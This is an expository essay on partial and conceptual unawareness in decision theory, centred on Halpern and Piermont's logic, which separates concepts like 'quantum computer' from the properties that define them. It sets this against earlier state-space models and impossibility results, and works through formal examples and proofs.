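# Conceptual unawareness in decision theory: how agents can value objects they cannot fully describe

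## What does it mean to value something you cannot describe?

Conceptual unawareness means having a word for a thing but lacking the concepts that define the word. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, usually model people who are aware of every alternative and every way the world might turn out, and who are uncertain only about which way it will. Since the late 1980s computer scientists and economists, and more recently philosophers, have modeled people who are aware of less. Most of this work is about possibilities that never occur to a person. A smaller part is about a person who only partly understands an idea but still wants the thing it refers to.

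A woman shopping for a computer has read in a magazine that quantum computers factor integers faster than conventional machines, and she would pay more for a quantum computer. She could not say what makes a computer quantum, because the article never mentioned qubit states, the concept on which quantum computing rests, and she has not come across it elsewhere. The example comes from *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018), which develops a logic for cases like hers.

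Halpern and Piermont compare the magazine reader with two other buyers. One has never heard of quantum computers, so she cannot ask herself what she would pay for one or which tasks it would suit. The other knows exactly what a quantum computer is. For simplicity, Halpern and Piermont define a quantum computer as a computer with one further feature, which they label QP, for "quantum property". The fully aware buyer then has the expressions "computer", "quantum computer" and "QP", the magazine reader has only the first two, and the unaware buyer has only "computer". Halpern and Piermont call a term defined by simpler features a concept, and those features properties. They call the magazine reader partially aware because she is aware of a concept but not of all the properties in its definition.

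A theorist can model the buyer who has never heard of quantum computers by leaving them out of the model, and can model the expert by including QP. Neither approach works for the magazine reader, because leaving quantum computers out removes her preference, while assuming she understands QP makes her an expert.

### Preference, utility and states

Someone prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Utilities are numbers that represent her preferences, with higher numbers for the options she likes better. If the magazine reader ranks a quantum computer over a laptop and a laptop over a tablet, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. To measure how much more she likes one thing than another, theorists use gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example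 of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 if the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

A person can rank holidays or computers by their names alone, without giving reasons, so the magazine reader's preferences are not puzzling so far. The difficulty arises when we introduce states of the world.

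A state is one complete way the world might be, complete in the sense that someone who knew the state would know what each of her choices would bring. For a person wondering whether to carry an umbrella, "it rains this afternoon" can do as a state. In the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function *f* that assigns an outcome to every state *s*. The agent attaches a probability *P*(*s*) to each state and a utility *u* to each outcome, and she values the act at its expected utility:

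U(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summing over all states.

A small example of how this goes wrong appears in a survey by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*. Someone has a sum of money and can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. What each choice is worth depends on the weather and on whether Haiti has a revolution:

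| Choice | Rain, Haiti calm | No rain, Haiti calm | Rain, revolution | No rain, revolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Save | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 |

If she thinks there is an even chance of rain, the umbrella is worth 5.5 to her and saving is worth 4. Investing is worth −1 if she puts the chance of a revolution at one in ten, and 8.9 if she puts it at one in a hundred. Now suppose she has never thought of a revolution, so she sees only two states, rain and no rain. She can still fill in the rows for the umbrella and for saving, but she has no correct number to write for the investment under either state, because its payoff depends on something she is not considering.

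### Uncertainty and unawareness

Uncertainty means not knowing which of several possibilities one has in mind is true. Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, or having no expression for it. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a basketball fan who does not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento in the 1996–97 season. He knows that he does not know, because he can go through the list of teams and check which results he remembers. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he does not know whether it will, and he is not aware that he does not know.

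The fan has not considered Toulouse, which is different from considering it and giving it zero probability. The survey gives a good reason to distinguish the two. Telling someone that an event might or might not happen gives her no information about whether it will, but if she was unaware of the event, the remark can change what she does. People also seem to act on the difference. One attraction of a short-term contract is that the parties can anticipate more of what matters in the near future than in the distant future. If they gave the distant surprises zero probability, they would see no harm in leaving them out of a long contract, and a short one would not have this attraction.

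Definitions of unawareness differ. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, mere absent-mindedness can make a person unaware. In one of their cases, a conservationist releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus and does not consider that the moth might itself become a pest. She could have thought of it, since she knows what a pest is. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, which is closer to the magazine reader's situation. No amount of concentration will give the magazine reader the notion of a qubit state, so in her case awareness has to mean having an expression available for thought and speech, whether or not she knows if what it says is true.

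She also differs from the basketball fan in that she can tell something is missing. Awareness of unawareness means knowing, or thinking it possible, that there is something one is unaware of. In Schipper's example, which he takes from Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist because she believes the specialist is aware of diseases she has never heard of and so cannot name. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) make the same point in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* with a man who is having a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations might forbid his driveway. (The economist Oliver Hart reported this oversight about his own house.) The man may well suspect that he has overlooked something, but he cannot know that he has overlooked the regulations, because then he would have thought of them.

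The magazine reader can describe what she is missing only as whatever makes a computer quantum. She knows where QP belongs but cannot say what it is, so she is not a counterexample. Her position is still more definite than that of the doctor, whose unknown diseases could be almost anything. It is also more definite than that of the people modeled in *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), who anticipate discovering consequences they cannot now imagine. They attach a utility to these consequences even though the consequences may turn out not to exist, whereas the quantum computer is already in the shop.

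### Knowing a sentence and having the words for it

Someone explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible and she is aware of it. The sentence "either quantum computers are faster than conventional ones or they are not" is true by logic alone. The magazine reader explicitly knows it, but the buyer does not, because she has never heard of quantum computers. Some logicians also speak of implicit knowledge, which does not require awareness. Schipper finds that notion hard to interpret here because it would mean Isaac Newton could know the theory of relativity while being unaware of it. Explicit knowledge is the useful kind for a theory of choice, because people can only deliberate with what they have in mind.

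This definition mentions both states and sentences, and models of unawareness differ in which they treat as basic. Semantic models describe agents by sets of states. For instance, they treat the proposition that a certain mould has antibiotic properties as the set of states in which it has them. Syntactic models describe agents by the sentences they can use. Economists have mostly preferred semantic models and computer scientists syntactic ones, but for many purposes the choice matters little.

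The magazine reader is aware of the sentence "this machine is a quantum computer" but unaware of "this machine is a computer with QP". If the definition of a quantum computer is the same in every state, the two sentences are true in exactly the same states, so a model that attaches awareness to sets of states implies that she is aware of both or of neither. Halpern and Piermont give this as a reason for working syntactically, since a concept, in their sense, stands for a piece of language, and a set of states does not preserve the wording.

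### Why she is a puzzle for the standard theory

Steele and Stefánsson describe the history of expected utility theory as gradually letting the agent define more of her own decision problem. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, the agent supplies only her desires, while the outcomes and their probabilities are given. Savage, and later the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, let her supply the probabilities too. But the theorist still lists the states and outcomes, and assumes the agent has the same list in mind.

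Savage's theory also requires the outcomes on that list to be specific in every respect that matters to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a person choosing lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse, and the theorist has to write "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The same rule applies to the magazine reader. Halpern and Piermont suppose that she thinks a quantum computer might be a machine with QP or one with some other property, QP′, and that she would want only a machine with QP. "I own a quantum computer" is then too coarse. The theorist can split it into two outcomes, but the magazine reader cannot, because she has no expression for either one.

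The magazine reader would not be stuck if she were merely uncertain. Suppose QP holds of the machine in state *s* and QP′ in state *s*′. A buyer who has both notions but does not know which state is actual can still put a price on the machine in each state, and she can offer to buy it on condition that the state is *s*. The magazine reader faces the same two states and machine, and may have the same doubts about it, but she cannot write down that condition.

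Perhaps the theorist could avoid the problem by letting the agent be uncertain about her own satisfaction. She may not know what a qubit is, but she can have opinions about how pleased she will be with the machine. Dekel and colleagues trace an idea of this kind to Peter Fishburn, who suggested in 1970 that states could be built from the available acts and the possible payoffs. With three acts, a state is a list of three numbers, one payoff for each act. Such a list is complete by construction, and they call this a natural way for a fully rational person to proceed when she knows that her picture of the world has gaps.

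Savage's theorem, however, requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. For a choice among three things, she would have to rank all functions from triples of real numbers to real numbers, and nearly all of these are options that nobody could offer her. Another drawback is that we could know she expects to be more pleased with the quantum computer without knowing what about it she expects to please her.

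### The question

The example needs a small change, because the magazine reader knows that quantum computers are fast at factoring. If she wants a machine for factoring integers, her preference rests on a feature she can name, and there is nothing to explain. So suppose the shop also stocks a conventional machine, *d*′, which factors just as fast as the quantum computer *d*, costs the same, and matches it in every other property she is aware of, but she still wants *d*.

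Suppose the agent cannot articulate the property that separates *d* from *d*′, meaning she cannot state it using only expressions she is aware of. Halpern and Piermont formulate three rival principles about whether she can still value the two machines differently, and on what basis. Under A1, the value of an object may depend on all its properties, including those she is unaware of. Under A2, it may depend only on the properties and concepts she is aware of, and under A3, only on the properties she is aware of. A3 requires her to value the two machines equally, but A2 allows her to prefer *d* because she has the term "quantum computer" and it applies to only one of them.

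## Why could earlier models of unawareness not represent this agent?

To apply A2 to the magazine reader, we need a model in which she has the term "quantum computer" but lacks QP, even though QP is part of the term's meaning. The model should also let her think that the two machines differ in some property or other, since she would hardly pay more for a word alone. Theorists had been modeling unawareness for thirty years when Halpern and Piermont wrote that none of the existing approaches was rich enough for partial awareness. Some of these approaches come closer than that suggests, but they fall short in different ways.

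### Lists of sentences

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal model of awareness in 1988. As Schipper presents it, the model has a set of states and specifies which sentences are true in each state and which states each agent considers possible. It also specifies which sentences each agent is aware of in each state. An agent cannot explicitly know a sentence she is not aware of.

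Schipper's running example is a firm whose shares are worth $100. A lawsuit might take $20 off the price and an innovation might add $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and a potential buyer has thought only of the innovation. There are four states, one for each combination, and neither person can rule out any of them. The owner's set contains "there will be a lawsuit" and what one can build from it, but nothing that mentions the innovation.

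The theorist can choose these sets freely, and can even include "A and B" while leaving out "B and A". Schipper suggests this might help model people who stop reading a page of search results once they find something satisfactory. Much of the later work adds the restriction that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it.

Even with this restriction, the model can represent part of the magazine reader's situation. It can include three basic propositions about a machine: "it is a computer", "it is a quantum computer", and "it has QP". Her set contains the first two but not the third, and "it is a quantum computer" is true in exactly the states where the machine is a computer and has QP. She is then aware of "it is a quantum computer" but unaware of "it is a computer and has QP", although the two sentences are true in exactly the same states.

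But basic propositions have no parts, so nothing in the model makes "quantum computer" a term with a definition. The theorist has only matched some truth values by hand. "This machine is a quantum computer" is no more related to the same sentence about the next machine than to a sentence about the weather. The magazine reader also cannot think that *some* property separates the machines, because the language has no quantifier for "some". Halpern and Rêgo later added quantifiers over propositions, but Halpern and Piermont note that this extended language still had nothing corresponding to a concept.

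### Unawareness as a lack of knowledge

Economists mostly worked without sentences. In their models an event *E* is a set of states, Ω is the set of all states, and *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows *E*. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1994 that someone is unaware of an event if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it:

*U*(*E*) = ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*)

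Here ¬ means the states outside a set, and ∩ means the states two sets share. Under this definition, an agent who always knows what she does not know is aware of everything, so only agents who lack that self-knowledge can be unaware of anything.

Dekel and colleagues test the definition on Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. In state *a* a man broke in and the dog barked, in state *b* a dog broke in and the cat howled, and in state *c* nobody broke in and the night was silent. Watson understands a bark or a howl, but he does not see that silence is informative, so in *c* he considers all three states possible. He therefore does not know in *c* that a man broke in. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he would have it in *a*, which he has not ruled out. By the definition, he is unaware of a human intruder.

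In *c*, the definition oddly makes Watson unaware that there was an intruder but aware that there was none. He does not know in any state that nobody broke in, and he knows that he does not know it, which the definition counts as awareness. Modica and Rustichini require an agent to be aware of an event whenever she is aware of its negation, so they would reject this model of Watson. Dekel and colleagues think the definition is at fault because it stops after two levels of not knowing. At the next level, Watson knows that he does not know that he does not know there was an intruder.

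For the magazine reader, the problem starts with the definition. *K* applies to sets of states, so the definition cannot separate "quantum computer" from "computer with QP". Dekel and colleagues also set her kind of case aside in a footnote. When they call a doctor of fifty years earlier unaware of AIDS, they mean that the doctor did not foresee such a disease, not that she had heard of AIDS but could not say what it was. In that second case, she would surely know that she did not know. The magazine reader has likewise heard of quantum computers but cannot say what they are.

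### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps a better definition would work. Dekel and colleagues asked whether *any* account of unawareness could succeed in a standard state space, and they required only three things of *U*:

- Plausibility: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). If she is unaware of *E*, she does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of *E* in particular, although she may know that she is unaware of something.
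- AU introspection: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). If she is unaware of *E*, she is unaware of being unaware of it.

The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, and ∅ is the set with no states. Now add necessitation, *K*(Ω) = Ω, which means that she always knows whatever is true in every state. The proof takes one line:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅

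The first step is AU introspection, and the second applies Plausibility to the event *U*(*E*). By KU introspection she never knows *U*(*E*), so ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) is the whole of Ω. By necessitation she always knows Ω. Therefore she is never unaware of any event *E*.

Necessitation may seem too strong an assumption for someone who is unaware of things, so Dekel and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker one. They assume only that a person who is aware of a proposition knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Even then, if she is unaware of one event, she is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

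They trace the problem to two features of standard models. The first, which they call real states, is that every proposition is either true or false in every state. The second, event sufficiency, is that if two propositions are true in the same states, an agent who knows one also knows the other, and an agent who is aware of one is also aware of the other. They see good reason to give up real states, because the theorist uses the same states to describe both the world and what the agent has in mind. If the agent has never thought of lawsuits, "there will be a lawsuit" should be neither true nor false in the states she imagines.

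Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with subjective states, loosely based on 1993 work by Modica and Rustichini, who published their own such model in 1999. The smallest version has one real state and one subjective state. The agent takes the subjective state to be the actual one. She knows whatever is true in it and is unaware of whatever is neither true nor false there.

### Several vocabularies

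*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004; journal version 2006) extends this approach to several people who reason about one another. It replaces the single state space with many, each with its own vocabulary for describing the world, and orders them from poorer to richer. Every state in a richer space projects onto a state in each poorer one, which is the same situation with some details left out. For the firm, the richest space has four states, and the spaces that can express only the lawsuit or only the innovation have two each. The actual state is in the richest space, but all the states the owner considers possible are in the lawsuit space. A person is aware of an event if the states she considers possible belong to a space rich enough to express it.

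All three axioms hold in these structures (Board, Chung and Schipper, 2010, *Two models of unawareness*), and so does necessitation. The theorem does not apply because the negation of an event here contains only states whose vocabulary can express that event. In the proof above, ¬*K*(*U*(*E*)) is therefore the set of states that can express *E*, rather than Ω, and the agent knows that event only if she is aware of *E*. The chain that ended in ∅ now ends in *U*(*E*), so it shows only that *U*(*E*) is contained in itself.

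We can partly fit the magazine reader into such a structure. Her space has "computer" and "quantum computer" in its vocabulary, and a richer space above it also has "QP". In the richer space, the quantum computers are exactly the computers with QP. But of the events "this is a quantum computer" and "this is a computer with QP", only the first can be expressed in her space, so she can be aware of it without being aware of the second.

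In these structures, the magazine reader cannot suspect that something is missing. Every state she considers possible is described in her own vocabulary, in which a quantum computer is just another sort of machine, and none of these states indicates that QP is missing. Halpern and Piermont are right that these structures cannot express awareness of unawareness. A model of the reader must express it, because she pays extra for a difference she knows exists but cannot name.

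### Unknown objects

Applied economists had already modeled people who suspect they are unaware of something. In a 2009 paper by Jean Tirole, a buyer and a seller negotiate over a product, knowing that a better design may exist that neither has thought of. Board and Chung (2021), in *Object-based unawareness*, give axioms for a class of models meant to cover such people and verify that all the introspection axioms hold. Agents in these models can be unaware of objects, such as a design or a legal right.

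Board and Chung describe an event by a pair (*R*, *S*), where *R* is the set of states in which it happens and *S* is the set of objects its description mentions. Adding "and a cat either meowed or kept quiet" to "the dog barked" leaves *R* unchanged but adds the cat to *S*, so the pair preserves some of the wording that a set of states alone would lose. A person is aware of an event if she is aware of every object in *S*.

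Object-based models cannot represent the magazine reader. She is aware of the machine standing in the shop, so these models make her aware of every event that involves no object other than the machine, including the event that it has QP. Halpern and Piermont can reproduce the object-based models within their own by removing all concepts and making every property available in every state.

The set-theoretic version that Board and Chung published in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design (2022) offers a partial way around this, because the description of a property can mention objects, as "taller than Jim" mentions Jim. If we treat qubit states as an object and write QP as "computes with qubit states", the magazine reader can be aware that the machine is a quantum computer, unaware that it computes with qubit states, and able to think that it computes with *something* she has never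 heard of. This works if the missing property involves an unfamiliar thing. Halpern and Piermont's QP is a basic feature whose description mentions nothing else, so this approach does not work for it.

### Can she have the whole without the parts?

The impossibility theorem was widely accepted by the time Fritz and Lederman (2015) argued, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, that it does not rule out standard state spaces. Dekel and colleagues let the laws of logic fail in subjective states, which are in the model only to describe what someone knows. Fritz and Lederman ask why the three axioms should have to hold in those states.

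Fritz and Lederman's argument starts from a real state in which all three axioms hold and an agent is unaware of *p*. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of *p*. By Plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of *p*. Theorists normally represent someone not knowing a claim by including a state in which the claim is false. Here that would be a state in which she *does* know that she is unaware of *p*, which violates KU introspection. So if the axioms hold in the real state, we should expect one of them to fail in some subjective state. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which necessitation holds everywhere, the axioms hold in the real state, and the agent is unaware of something there. This seems to me to fully answer the theorem as stated.

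They then prove a new impossibility result whose assumptions need to hold only in the real state. Suppose that anyone aware of the negation of a proposition is aware of the proposition, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of *p* and of *q*. If the agent is aware of an event *E*, she is also aware of Ω, because *E* is the same set as *E* ∩ Ω. She is therefore aware of ∅, whose negation is Ω. But ∅ is the same set as ∅ ∩ *F* for every event *F*, so she is aware of every event.

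To keep standard state spaces, we have to deny that awareness of a conjunction implies awareness of its parts. Fritz and Lederman think this is reasonable for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. The police inspector in the Holmes story could conceive of the dog doing nothing in the night, but he was not attending to it until Holmes mentioned it. Fritz and Lederman allow that standard state spaces may not suit one of these three kinds of awareness, but they see no reason why such spaces should fail for the other two.

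The magazine reader makes a good case for denying the principle that being aware of a conjunction requires being aware of each conjunct. In a standard state space, the event that the machine is a quantum computer is the same as the event that it is a computer and has QP. She is aware of this event under the name "quantum computer", but she is unaware of QP. If we deny the principle, we must also count her as aware that the machine is a computer with QP, since that is the same event. This may be harmless if awareness is a relation to the event itself, but it is a mistake if we want to know what she can ask for in a shop, because she cannot ask for "a computer with QP".

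Holliday's *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also lets a person be aware of a conjunction without being aware of each part. Like Heifetz and colleagues, Holliday uses states that describe the world only partially and orders them by how much they specify. Someone can therefore be aware of a coarse description and unaware of a finer one, like a person who has the coarse idea of a quantum computer and none of the detail. Holliday represents awareness directly, with its own function from states to sets of states, rather than defining it through knowledge as Modica and Rustichini did. He also rejects Dekel and colleagues' version of Plausibility.

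### Does the model need a language?

Halpern and Piermont claim that a purely semantic framework cannot express contracts that involve concepts, because concepts stand for pieces of language. They add that awareness of unawareness "seems difficult to express" in such a framework.

The remark about awareness of unawareness is too pessimistic. Board and Chung's 2022 paper, which first circulated in 2008, contains a counterexample. A man buying insurance is aware of nothing except his own income, and the insurer is aware of more. The event "the insurer is aware of something that the insured is not" happens in every state, and its description names no particular object, so it is represented by the pair (Ω, ∅), the set of all states and the empty set of objects. The man is trivially aware of every object in the empty set, and the event happens in every state he considers possible, so he explicitly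 knows that the insurer is aware of something he is not. Fritz and Lederman also report that they can add quantifiers over propositions to their standard state spaces without difficulty.

Halpern and Piermont's argument is stronger for concepts. The magazine reader may be unsure how a quantum computer is defined, and the definition may differ between the states she considers possible. To represent this, a state has to specify the term's definition as well as the machines it applies to, because two different definitions can apply to exactly the same machines. Neither the ordered vocabularies nor the object-based pairs include definitions. One could presumably add them to a model built from sets, but they would then serve the same function as a language. Halpern and Piermont's model explicitly includes definitions. Each state assigns to each concept an expression built from properties, and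 an agent can have the concept without having the properties in that expression.

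## How does a concept differ from a property?

In Halpern and Piermont's model, a property such as QP stands for a set of objects, while a concept such as "quantum computer" stands for an expression, "computer and QP". Either can be true or false of a machine, so it is not obvious why a theorist needs both.

### The ingredients

The language has names for objects, symbols for properties and symbols for concepts. The simplest sentences apply a property or concept to a name, such as C(*q*), "*q* is a computer". Longer sentences use ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ⇒ (if … then) and ⇔ (if and only if). Variables stand for either objects or properties, so ∀*x* means "for every object *x*" and ∀*Y* means "for every property *Y*". Replacing ∀ with ∃ changes "for every" to "for some". For any sentence φ, the language also has the sentences *A*φ, "the agent is aware of φ", and *K*φ, "the agent explicitly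 knows φ". If there are several agents, each has her own *A* and *K*.

A model consists of a set of states, together with the states that each agent considers possible in each of them. Each state also specifies:

- a language, meaning the property and concept symbols in use there, which can vary between states so that an agent can be unsure whether she is aware of everything;
- an awareness set for each agent, which contains all the names and some or all of the other symbols in the state's language;
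- a set of objects for each property;
- a Boolean combination of properties for each concept, built only from properties in the state's language.

A name, like a serial number, refers to the same object in every state and gives no information about what the object is like. Every agent has all the names. Agents also know what they are aware of, so an agent has the same awareness set in all the states she considers possible.

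The rules for truth in a state *s* are as follows, where P is any property, Q is any concept and *d* is any name.

- P(*d*) is true if P is in the language of *s* and *d* belongs to the set that *s* assigns to P.
- Q(*d*) is true if Q is in the language of *s* and *d* satisfies the expression that *s* assigns to Q.
- ¬φ is true if φ is in the language of *s* but not true there, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are.
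- ∀*x*φ is true if φ is true with every name in place of *x*.
- ∀*Y*φ is true if φ is true with every Boolean combination of the state's properties in place of *Y*.
- *A*φ is true if every property and concept symbol in φ is in the agent's awareness set.
- *K*φ is true if *A*φ is true and φ is true in every state she considers possible.

These rules make partial awareness possible by treating Q differently for truth and for awareness. We replace Q with its definition to find out whether Q(*d*) is true, but we check only for the symbol Q to find out whether the agent is aware of Q(*d*).

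### Two computers

In a model with one state and two machines, *q* and *c*, both machines are computers, but only *q* has QP. The concept Q, "quantum computer", is defined as "C and QP". The magazine reader's awareness set contains the names C and Q, but not QP.

Q(*q*) is true, because replacing Q with its definition gives C(*q*) ∧ QP(*q*), and *q* has both properties. Q(*c*) is false, because *c* lacks QP. The magazine reader considers only one state possible, so she explicitly knows every true sentence that she is aware of:

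| Sentence | True? | Is she aware of it? | Does she know it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q(*q*) | yes | yes | yes |
| C(*q*) ∧ QP(*q*) | yes | no | no |
| ¬Q(*c*) | yes | yes | yes |
| QP(*q*) ∨ ¬QP(*q*) | yes | no | no |
| ∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇒ C(*x*)) | yes | yes | yes |
| ∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ C(*x*) ∧ QP(*x*)) | yes | no | no |

The first two rows are about the same machine, and the second is the first with the definition written out, but she knows only the first. She also knows that every quantum computer is a computer, which is part of what the definition implies. She cannot understand the definition itself, which is in the last row.

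A concept's definition may also change from state to state. Suppose the language has another property, QP′, which neither machine has. In a second state, *s*′, both machines have the same properties as before, but "quantum computer" means "C and QP′". Q(*q*) is then true in the first state and false in *s*′, even though *q* itself has not changed. If an expert who is aware of everything cannot tell which of the two states is actual, she knows QP(*q*) but not Q(*q*). She knows all of the machine's properties and is unsure only what "quantum computer" means. The magazine reader would not know Q(*q*) either, and she has no sentence like QP(*q*) that she could know instead.

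Halpern and Piermont use a more drastic change in one of their examples. A quantum computer must have properties P and Q in two of the three states, but in the third it must have none of the three properties in the language. The machine for sale has none of them in the third state, so it counts as a quantum computer there.

### Why "every property" means "every expression"

Here the variable *Y* in ∀*Y* ranges over expressions, whereas in most logics that allow ∀*Y* it ranges over sets of objects. In the two-computer model, suppose *Y* stood for the set {*q*}, and we asked whether the magazine reader is aware of *Y*(*q*). She is if we write the set as Q, but not if we write it as QP. The question has no answer until we choose an expression, so we evaluate ∀*Y* by substituting expressions and checking the resulting sentence.

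The same goes for objects. To evaluate a sentence such as ∀*x* *A*(C(*x*)), we have to replace *x* with something that can occur in a sentence, so every object needs a name. The expressions that replace *Y* may be compound. If we replace *Y* with "C and not QP", then *Y*(*c*) becomes C(*c*) ∧ ¬QP(*c*).

Concepts cannot replace *Y*. In the two-computer model, only C, QP and combinations of these using "and", "or" and "not" can replace it. This restriction matters more than the definitions do.

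### What the definition adds

Suppose we dropped the definitions and had each state assign Q the set of machines that Q applies to, as it does for a property. We would keep Q on a separate list from the properties, so that Q still could not replace *Y*, and we would require its set to match some Boolean combination of the state's properties. Would any sentence change its truth value?

Replacing the definition with the set of objects that satisfy it would not change the truth value of any sentence. Only the rule for Q(*d*) would change, and it would give the same result, because *d* belongs to the set exactly when it satisfies the definition. The rules for awareness and for ∀*Y* don't use the definition.

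Halpern and Piermont use this freedom in their proof that their axioms are complete. They build a model from a list of sentences and must choose a definition for each concept. They can use any expression that the list makes equivalent to the concept, and if there are several, they pick the first in some ordering. In the two-computer model, "C and QP" and "QP" both apply only to *q*, so either could be the definition of Q.

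Partial awareness has a small problem because it depends on which properties occur in a concept's definition, even when different definitions apply to the same things. Someone aware of Q and QP but not of C (being a computer) would be partially aware of Q if its definition is "C and QP" and fully aware if it is "QP", although exactly the same sentences would be true in both cases. Adding a state in which something other than a computer has QP would separate these two definitions, but no state can separate "C and QP" from "C and QP, and either R or not R". Under the latter definition, a person who has never heard of R is only partially aware of Q, even though R makes no difference to what Q applies to.

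Each state specifies a definition, but that definition can be described in the language only through the objects it applies to. If two definitions apply to the same machines in every state, no sentence of this logic can express an agent's doubt about which is right. Awareness supports Halpern and Piermont's case for a syntactic model better than definitions do, because the magazine reader's awareness set must include Q but not QP, even though both apply to the same machine.

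The definition is still useful to the theorist because it gives the word a meaning and guarantees that some combination of properties matches the concept, which the theorist would otherwise have to assume separately.

### If a concept were one more property

A more radical change would be to put Q on the list of properties, so that it could replace *Y* as well. This would change what the agent can say about her own situation. Take the sentence

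∀*Y*(*A*(*Y*(*q*)) ⇒ (*Y*(*q*) ⇔ *Y*(*c*))),

which means that every property she is aware of belongs to both machines or to neither. In the two-computer model it is true. C is the only property in her awareness set, and nothing built from C alone can separate two computers. But if Q could replace *Y*, the sentence would be false, since she is aware of Q and it applies only to *q*. She could no longer say that the properties she is aware of fail to separate the machines, because "being a quantum computer" would be one of those properties.

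The axiom that Halpern and Piermont add for concepts depends on the same restriction. It reads

∃*X*(∀*x*(Q(*x*) ⇔ *X*(*x*))),

or, in words, some Boolean combination of properties applies to exactly the objects that Q applies to. The axiom holds in every state whose language includes Q, because the definition of Q is such a combination. If Q were itself a property, we could satisfy the axiom by putting Q in place of *X*, and it would tell us nothing.

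Objects that have all the same properties satisfy all the same Boolean combinations of properties, so by the axiom they must fall under the same concepts. In the two-computer model, the magazine reader knows that Q applies to *q* and not to *c*. By the axiom, some combination of properties also applies to *q* and not to *c*. Q itself is not on the list of properties, and no combination she is aware of distinguishes *q* from *c*, so there must be a property that she is unaware of.

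The axiom requires a little more than this when there are infinitely many objects. Suppose each of the machines *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃, … has a property that no other machine has, and a term applies to exactly the even-numbered ones. Any two machines differ in some property. But an expression in this language can contain only finitely many properties, so it applies either to finitely many machines or to all but finitely many. No expression applies to exactly the even-numbered machines, so the term cannot be a concept in this model, though it could be a property. This problem does not arise with finitely many objects, because we can describe each object by the properties that separate it from the others and join the descriptions with "or".

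One of Halpern and Piermont's other axioms does not account for the difference between concepts and properties. It states that if ∀*X*φ is true, then φ is true when *X* is replaced by any Boolean combination of properties *or any concept*. An engineer who is aware of C and QP but has never come across the term "quantum computer" is aware of every property in the language, so ∀*X* *A*(*X*(*q*)) is true of her. Replacing *X* with Q gives *A*(Q(*q*)), which is false. The axiom therefore fails in their own models, and their claim that the axioms are sound (that they prove only valid sentences) is wrong as printed.

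We can fix this by dropping "or with any concept". We lose nothing for sentences that do not mention awareness or knowledge, because the axiom for concepts already supplies a combination of properties that applies to the same objects as Q, and we can use that combination instead. Unawareness can also go the other way, as with the engineer, who is aware of everything in the definition but lacks the word.

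### Two lists for each object

Properties and concepts also enter separately into the principles about value. For each object in each state, Halpern and Piermont collect the properties it has and the concepts it falls under, and then keep only those that the agent is aware of. The magazine reader's lists are:

| Object | Properties she is aware of | Concepts she is aware of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *q* | C | Q |
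| *c* | C | none |

A3 compares only the property lists, which are the same here, while A2 also compares the concept lists. If Q were a property, it would appear in the property list for *q*, and A3 would let her prefer *q* just as A2 does. If every concept were reclassified as a property, A2 and A3 would be the same principle.

An object can also have the same properties in two states but fall under different concepts, if a definition changes between them. In *s*′, where "quantum computer" means "C and QP′", *q* has the same properties as in the first state but no longer falls under Q. Halpern and Piermont remark that objects with the same properties must be instances of the same concepts, and conclude that adding concepts to A1 would make no difference to it. This is correct within a single state, but not between these two. A1 requires the magazine reader to value *q* equally in both, while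 A2 lets her value it less in *s*′ because the word no longer applies to it. Whether an agent should care about this is debatable.

### Models without concepts

Halpern and Piermont say that two earlier models are special cases of their model that have no concepts. The first, from Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), uses whole propositions such as *p*, "it is raining", rather than objects and properties. It already gives each state its own language, and its variables range over sentences, so it can express "there is a sentence that I am unaware of".

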